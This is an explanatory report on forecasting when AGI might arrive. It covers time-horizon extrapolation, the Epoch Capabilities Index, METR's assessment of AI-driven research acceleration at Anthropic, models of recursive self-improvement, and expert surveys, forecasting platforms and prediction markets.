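If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months from Astra's release in September 2026, an AI would do year-long tasks at 80% reliability in about May 2029. If it doubles every seven months, that date would be about May 2031. At 50% reliability, with four-month doublings, an AI would do them in about August 2028. The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons was closer to tenfold for Opus 4.6, and if the same is true of Astra, the 80% dates would be one doubling later, which is four or seven months.

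An error in the starting horizon shifts the forecast surprisingly little. Opus 4.6's range of 5 to 66 hours spans a factor of 13, but that is only 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at four months per doubling. The doubling time matters more because it is multiplied by the number of doublings remaining. A forecaster applying the seven-month trend to o3's 110-minute horizon in April 2025 would have expected a 40-hour horizon in about November 2027. Astra reached it 14 months earlier, which implies a doubling time of just under four months, though the comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different task sets. Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation put a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the current rate, it would arrive in spring 2027.

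The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard, which the data contradict. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of the fast growth since 2023 probably came from crossing this easy stretch. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily up to the longest task in the data, but a 2,000-hour target is more than 60 times longer than that task.

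### A second measure, and whether progress has sped up

Time horizons depend on one organization's tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardized exams. The method assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. This lets researchers compare an old model with a new one even if the two took different tests, as long as other models took both tests.

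Epoch's index uses an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Jaeho Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch puts the recent pace at 14 points a year, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch also scores some subjects separately. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Only the software score is directly relevant to the Automated Coder.

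At 14 points a year, a model should reach 180 in about September 2027, but nobody knows what a model with that score could do. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this is a drawback of combining so many tests, because the combined score no longer has a unit like hours. The index is better suited to checking whether the pace has changed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April with four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, which for METR's measure means a constant doubling time. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

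A flexible curve will nearly always fit the past better than a straight line, so Epoch judged the curves on data it had held back. It fitted each curve to the early models only, checked the curve's predictions for the following months, then added one more model and repeated. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months.

Progress accelerated on three of the four measures, but not on WeirdML. The best predictor for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. They started from a higher level than ordinary models and improved two to three times faster. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before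 reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

This supports using the faster doubling time of around four months instead of seven, but it doesn't settle whether doubling times will keep getting shorter. A fit with two straight lines implies that progress sped up once and then held steady, which gives 38 months in the first row of the table. Several curves that keep bending upwards predicted almost as well, and they give a figure closer to 25 months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports newer evidence from METR that capabilities at Anthropic were improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, which suggests further acceleration at one company at least.

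### Tidy software tasks and real work

All three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest in these subjects because a computer can check the answers. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. If AI's horizon in some profession is a hundredth of its horizon in software, that profession is 6.6 doublings behind, or 27 months if each doubling takes four months.

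Even within software, METR's tasks are less messy than real jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no task requires working with anybody else, and mistakes are penalized in few of them. Witkin also argues that METR timed too few people and that the sample was biased, and concludes that the results tell us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, given what Kwa and colleagues found when they scored their longer tasks for messiness, counting features such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved on them at about the same pace. If this holds for real work, messiness delays the arrival date by a fixed number of doublings, and the trend can still be used to forecast it.

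Evidence from inside the companies makes this harder to believe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each pair of rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are very crude because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons are far below the range of task lengths those points cover. The tasks may also have become harder as staff came to trust the agents with more.

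The author and investor Ramez Naam gets the same 16 minutes for OpenAI, and nine minutes for Google. In Faisal's summary, extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher than these figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is also growing, which would be worse for the method than a large but steady gap. Starting from 16 minutes, reaching a 2,000-hour horizon would take 12.9 doublings, or 51 months at four months each, and longer if real-world doublings are slower.

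Part of the gap may come from whose time is counted. When METR tested people on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's task lengths resemble the contractors' times, because the people it timed were new to each task. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, one of OpenAI's hours equals several of METR's. That could explain much of a 40-fold gap, but not why the gap would widen.

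Models' judgment has to be assessed separately. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The best recent models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it a year earlier, but METR has too few such tasks to estimate a doubling time. Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

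### Which horizon amounts to AGI

The 2,000-hour target is a convention. Nobody has shown that an AI able to do year-long software tasks would be an Automated Coder, let alone better than top experts at nearly everything. If the time horizon starts at Astra's 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, AI reaches a one-month horizon in about 7 months, a one-year horizon in 20 and a ten-year horizon in 32. Changing the target from one month to ten years therefore moves the forecast by about two years, using the same evidence. The date also depends on whether the forecaster requires 50% or 80% reliability, and even 80% is far too low for work where mistakes have serious consequences.

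It is also unclear what would count as a year-long task. METR counts only work that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Much of what an employee does in a year might break down into pieces of a few days, and a horizon of weeks would then be enough for most of it. Other work, such as directing a research program, may depend on lessons that take years to learn. METR could hardly measure a year-long horizon directly, because timing two people on each of 50 year-long tasks would take 200,000 hours, about 80 times the total timed human work in the original study.

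## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it in the same way. That may be wrong if AI now does part of the work of building AI, because each better model is also better at helping with research. In the full version of this feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. A developer that expects such a loop should move its AGI forecast earlier, possibly by years.

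People often confuse labour uplift with research acceleration. Labour uplift is how many times more productive a worker is with AI than without it. Research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. If AI helps every engineer at a company do twice as much, the labour uplift is 2, but the company's models may improve only slightly faster.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

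The best evidence on research acceleration comes from a single company. METR staff studied internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) appeared a week later. According to the summary quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and code records. METR also held about 15 interviews. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't try the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to.

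The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company made about two years of progress in one. The unreleased models matter a lot to this result. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Without them, a sceptic could attribute the whole change to one unusually good model.

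The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for METR's choices about how to analyse the scores. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

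METR weighed all this with evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. That range is wide enough to disrupt a plan, because progress that would have taken three years at the old pace takes 28 months at 1.3 times, 18 months at twice and 12 months at three times.

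### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because compute growth hadn't sped up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. This estimate is much less certain than the index result. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

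Another possible explanation is the training methods behind reasoning models, which Epoch AI linked to the faster progress across the field. These methods could speed up progress even if people wrote every line of code. But METR's baseline period already includes the early reasoning models, so the methods can't easily explain all of a doubling after October 2025.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a person who works faster may still have to wait days for a training run to finish. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May, it also objected to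 the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Code output is a second rough indicator. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but admits that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies a labour uplift above 2 for Anthropic's researchers, even though coding is only part of their job. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is generous because AI tends to write long-winded code. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

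None of this amounts to full recursive self-improvement. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to model training.

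Outsiders can check very little of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check but defended them. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

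Still, METR's judgment is better than relying on what the company chooses to publish. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration.

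### Trials with software developers

Experiments can show what people using AI would have done without it, which surveys and code counts can't, and METR has run two. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without, and took 19% longer with the tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) round this to 20% in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

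METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but it ran into problems that were themselves informative. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who did take part tended to leave out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long a single task took.

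The missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of the tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the developer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the researchers will find no effect. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably too low. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, gives the range as 1.04 to 1.2 and treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Its own sources for mid-2026 include an April survey of Anthropic staff with a geometric mean of 4, and Kokotajlo puts the uplift for coding at 2.

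The trial and the polls don't strictly contradict each other. The trial measured open-source developers using the public tools of late 2025 and early 2026, while Anthropic's staff were polled in October about a much stronger internal model. But self-reports are probably inflated too, and no experiment shows by how much. A frontier developer is better placed to find out than METR was, because it can require its own engineers to take part. It could take tasks from its real backlog, randomly choose which ones engineers do without AI, and measure the calendar time until each is finished. This would delay some work, but a company about to spend billions based on its labour uplift should be willing to accept that.

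### From faster researchers to faster progress

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's findings imply a research acceleration of 1.7 due to AI alone. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's index result gives about the same number. They stress that this is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times more productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.)

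Models improve through better software and more training compute. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth in capabilities. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

Software progress, in turn, takes more than researchers. They have to test their ideas, and the tests need compute. Economists often describe two inputs that depend on each other with a Cobb-Douglas function:

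software progress = (research labour)ᵃ × (experiment compute)¹⁻ᵃ

Cotra sets a to about ½, which makes labour and experiment compute equally important. If experiment compute stays the same, tripling software progress then takes nine times the labour, because the square root of 9 is 3. Her full range for this increase in labour is 4 to 9 times.

The same assumptions show how different the two meanings of "1.7" are:

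- With a labour uplift of 1.7, software progress speeds up by √1.7, or about 1.3 times. The overall pace is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.15 times the old one.
- For a research acceleration of 1.7, software must improve 2.4 times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. That takes a labour uplift of 2.4², or about 5.8.

If a company takes METR's figure to mean that its people get 1.7 times as much done, it is underestimating the change in its researchers' work by a factor of more than three.

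Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work, and the labour uplift has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that Anthropic's uplift might now be about 10, which she notes is surprisingly close to the 12 in the staff polls. The match is only slightly reassuring, because Cotra says that substantially more or less is plausible, and the estimate is sensitive to the exponent. With a at 0.55, tripling software progress takes 7.4 times the labour instead of 9. An uplift of 10 in her sense is also a very strong claim, equivalent to giving each researcher ten working days, including time for thinking and reading, for every day that passes. The staff, who voted with emoji, probably didn't mean that.

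### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model uses relationships like these to forecast dates. It simulates an AI company's research many times with different parameter values, and the spread of the results is the forecast. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The simulation uses the same formulas throughout, but progress depends on something different at each of three stages.

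**Coding.** This stage ends with an Automated Coder. The original model set the requirement for one by extrapolating time horizons, then adjusted for inputs that might grow more slowly and for AI's help with research. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift. They prefer coding uplift because nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. A simple version of this method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. (They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all.)

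time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's values were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The quantity in brackets is 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. If the present uplift was 4, as the April survey suggested, the coder arrives in September 2027. If the uplift was 1.04, the lower bound from METR's trial, the coder arrives in spring 2030, about two and a half years later than with the survey's figure.

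**Research taste.** Once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding help less and less, because the company can run only as many experiments as its compute allows. Further gains have to come from research taste, the ability to choose better experiments. If a team has enough compute for 100 experiments a month and one in 20 leads to an improvement, it gets five improvements a month. If AI's judgment raises that rate to one in ten, the team gets ten with the same compute. In the model, the length of this stage depends on how much automated coding has sped up research, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher.

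In the feedback stage, AI does all the research, and its improvements go into the next round. The simulations diverge widely here. In some, AI goes from Superhuman AI Researcher to far beyond human ability in months. In others, progress stalls and needs more compute to continue. The outcome depends largely on how fast AI's research taste improves compared with how fast new ideas become harder to find. The August revision made the very fastest outcomes less likely, because the model now accounts for a company having to train a new AI model before it can benefit from a discovery.

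### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A much simpler model shows what decides the race. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the loop as a chain. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Tom Davidson gives the chain in words, but the standard economic model of research, which one of his earlier forecasting models also used, turns it into an equation. With S for the level of AI software and k for a constant, and with compute held fixed:

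growth rate of S = k × S^(σλ − β)

Each Greek letter measures the strength of one link:

- σ is how many times research labour doubles when S doubles.
- λ is how many times total research effort doubles when labour doubles. It is low if experiments are short of compute.
- β is how many times effort has to double to keep the growth rate steady after S has doubled. It is high if ideas quickly become harder to find.

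Each time S doubles, effort doubles σλ times, while the effort needed to hold the pace doubles β times. If the ratio r = σλ/β is above 1, effort grows faster than the effort needed, so each doubling of S takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

Two hypothetical companies each take six months to complete their first doubling. Both have a σ of 3 and a β of 1.2. The first has plenty of compute for experiments, so its λ is 0.5 and its r is 1.25. The second has less, so its λ is 0.3 and its r is 0.75. Each doubling takes 2^(β − σλ) times as long as the last, which is 0.81 for the first company and 1.23 for the second.

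| Doubling of S | Months with r = 1.25 | Months with r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Third | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| Fifth | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| All five | 20.7 | 47.5 |

In theory, the first company would fit any number of doublings into 32 months. In practice some physical limit would stop it, but perhaps only after its AI had far surpassed every human researcher. The second company would keep improving, but more and more slowly unless it added compute or staff.

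The two companies look identical during the first doubling, so the doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't settle the argument about recursive self-improvement. After METR's assessment, Davidson moves strongly towards an early date for full automation of AI research, because AI is better at research than he had realized and is improving faster. He moves only moderately towards an explosion afterwards, because he thinks the evidence greatly strengthens the link from better AI to more labour but strengthens the other two links much less. He still thinks the loop "could go either way". Even if it fades, he expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster, which would be more than enough to invalidate a plan based on the old trend.

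### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's result surprised the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of its model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues responded by estimating in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | What it extrapolates | Superhuman AI Researcher |
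|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in research productivity from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
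| Davidson's simple model | The feedback loop, assuming that software alone can sustain it | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's estimate of 1.7 | Median of February 2027 |

Taking everything into account, all the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the demanding sense of AGI, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, which might not hold now that Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slowdown.

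The earliest date in the table is the least trustworthy. To get it, the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. For the most aggressive version of the model, less than 4% of simulations remain. These are also unusual in other ways. In the typical one, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026. Filtering works well if the model is sound and the world happened to take an unlikely path, but if the model is wrong, the remaining simulations may match the evidence for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had failed and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because that implied a slower rise than in most of the remaining simulations.

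The agreement among the methods is also weaker than the table suggests, because they share much of their evidence. Most rely on METR's assessment, Anthropic's index or reports from Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic's progress has been less dramatic than METR thinks, most of the dates are too early. The one outlier, mid-2028, comes from extrapolating self-reported uplift. Lifland and colleagues think self-reports may be too optimistic, but an exponential trend may be too conservative.

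It would be reckless for a developer to leave 2027 out of its plans, but it would be a mistake to treat the date as settled, since the same forecasters were surprised this badly within three months.

### Compute, harder ideas and a single company

The oldest objection to recursive self-improvement is that experiments need chips, which AI researchers can't produce just by thinking. The strong form of this objection is that extra labour makes hardly any difference while compute grows at its usual rate. Davidson thinks Anthropic has refuted this form, because progress roughly doubled after labour accelerated but compute didn't.

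*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the second half of that claim. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but a company also needs compute to test ideas. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for this. Tadepalli uses a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, and finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

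A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose labour and research compute are both 2.5 times what they would have been on the old trend, so software improves 2.5 times as fast. With the extra labour alone, software would have improved 2.5^0.55, or 1.66, times as fast. Labour alone therefore accounts for 0.66 of the 1.5 increase, or 44%.

If Tadepalli is right, the doubled pace is much weaker evidence about whether extra labour can overcome a shortage of chips, because Anthropic added both labour and chips. Further acceleration would also depend on buying compute, which no company can double at will. But Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. METR saw compute figures from many parts of the company before making its 80% guess, and Anthropic redacted the details. Publishing the company's research compute by quarter would do much to settle the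 question.

A milder version of the objection still stands, which is that compute may not have held research back yet but could do so once more of it is automated. Davidson considers this the most plausible version. He adds that some algorithms may work only in very large training runs, in which case AI researchers couldn't discover or use them until the company had more chips. METR, by contrast, saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

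The growing difficulty of finding new ideas is a separate problem, since it would slow research even with unlimited chips. So far, labour uplift appears to have risen fast enough to compensate. If the staff polls are even roughly right about the direction, it doubled within a few months. METR also found no sign of strongly diminishing returns. But AI has to keep delivering such gains, and research could slow if even one generation of models falls short.

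Generalizing from Anthropic is also risky. The estimate is lower, at 1.4, when other developers' models are included, which suggests either that the rest of the field is accelerating less or that part of Anthropic's gain was catching up. Other developers' unreleased models could change this comparison, and nobody has done a comparable assessment at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Another developer should therefore treat 1.7 as a possible value for itself and measure its actual value.

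The index covers tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. Research taste is an example of such work, because nobody has an answer key for which experiment to run next. The best available measurement is therefore least informative about research taste, the ability on which the second stage of the AI Futures Model depends. METR also warns that the index may understate progress, since it has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

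### Putting the loop into a date

A date taken from the time-horizon trend should be adjusted only for a further change in pace. Doubling times of around four months come from recent models, so they already reflect whatever help AI gave developers in building those models. A planner who accepts METR's result and halves the wait implied by the trend would count that acceleration twice.

The time-horizon trend implied a wait of 32 months from September 2026 for AI that can do year-long software tasks at 80% reliability. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the wait falls to 23 months. If ideas become harder to find faster than AI improves, and each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the wait rises to 46 months, until July 2030. Halving the wait to 16 months would require each doubling to take about a fifth less time than the last, starting immediately.

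The developer can tell sooner than outsiders which of these paths it is on. Each quarter it should record the growth of its capabilities index, its research headcount, its compute for experiments, and the labour uplift measured on randomized tasks. If the index keeps accelerating while headcount and compute grow at their old rates, the loop is probably getting stronger. If the index accelerates only when the company buys more chips, the purchasing plan will be a better guide to when AGI will arrive than the model of the loop.

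## Using surveys, forecasting platforms and public predictions

A developer can check its own estimate of when AGI will arrive against other people's forecasts. Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because people answered different questions at different times. Before relying on a forecast, the developer needs to know who made it, when they made it and exactly what question they were answering.

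### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey is now mainly of historical interest. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published in leading AI venues. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The two dates were 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Earlier surveys in the series, starting with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had found a similar gap.

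| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Respondents in the occupations group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made the obstacles easier to picture. They may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

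A smaller change of wording also mattered. Half the respondents were given probabilities and had to name years, while the other half were given years and had to name probabilities. For the "every task" question, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away (about 2040) and the second group's was 34 years away (about 2057). The published date of 2047 weights the two versions equally. The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 is smaller than either wording effect, but it is probably real because both surveys used the same mix of wordings.

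The survey also included narrower questions. On one of these, respondents expected it to take 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one in 2026, more than 20 years earlier than they expected. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), surveys like this may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field. If this one did, its respondents still underestimated how soon AI would solve such a problem.

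### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides more recent opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, surveys the panel's computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy experts every month. It also surveys superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May.

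LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

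It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI in 2050", but 2050 is the median only if AGI arrives this century. The overall chances are lower:

- By 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- By 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the expert who gave the median probability and the expert who gave the median date are probably different people.

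To answer the question, panelists must also predict the panel's future opinion, so a panelist should answer 2040 if they expect AGI in 2035 but think their colleagues will take five years to admit it has arrived. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics found an error in how the institute had presented an earlier question of this type, and the institute revised its report.

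LEAP's definition is less demanding than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, yet LEAP's date is decades later than the AI Futures Project's, so the difference in definitions can't explain most of the disagreement. Timing explains some of it, since the LEAP panel answered about six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

The panel has already underestimated the pace of AI progress on a question that is easier to check. The median expert thought AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028, but GPT-6 Astra's estimated 80% horizon was already eight hours in September 2026. The panel also expected a horizon of about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

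### Metaculus, small teams and prediction markets

Metaculus is a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public. Its main AGI question is when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", as quoted in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as an AI, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car. The model car requirement makes the date depend on robotics, so a system could replace a developer's entire research staff and still not qualify.

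In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put AGI about 50 years away, according to TechBullion (2026). By the start of 2025 the median was July 2031, and 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that it moved later, to November 2033, over the following year. In early 2026 the forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. All these figures predate the autumn's news, so a planner should look up the current ones.

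Small teams of skilled forecasters can be more careful, but their work often reaches the public second-hand. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Samotsvety, a team with a very strong record, gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and 50% by 2041. The article dates this forecast to January 2026, but the figures match an update Samotsvety published in January 2023, so they are probably almost four years old. Sentinel, another forecasting group, has a more useful recent estimate. In November it moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as reported in Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), among other coverage.

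People bet money on outcomes in prediction markets, and the price serves as a probability. In January 2026, Kalshi's price implied a 40% chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030, while Polymarket's implied a 9% chance of AGI by 2027. A market needs an event that a referee can verify, which for AGI usually means a company's announcement. Whether a remark like Brockman's at Astra's launch counts depends on the contract's wording, and OpenAI could settle such a bet at any time by issuing a press release. These prices are useful for planning for the publicity around AGI, but they contain little information about when AI will outperform top researchers.

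### What people in the field predict

Company leaders mostly give early dates. TechBullion collected several predictions from early 2026, and the last row of the table comes from OpenAI's published goal.

| Who | When | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AGI by the end of 2026, if xAI's infrastructure grows as planned |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AGI within a few years, possibly by 2027 |
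| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks in 12 to 18 months |
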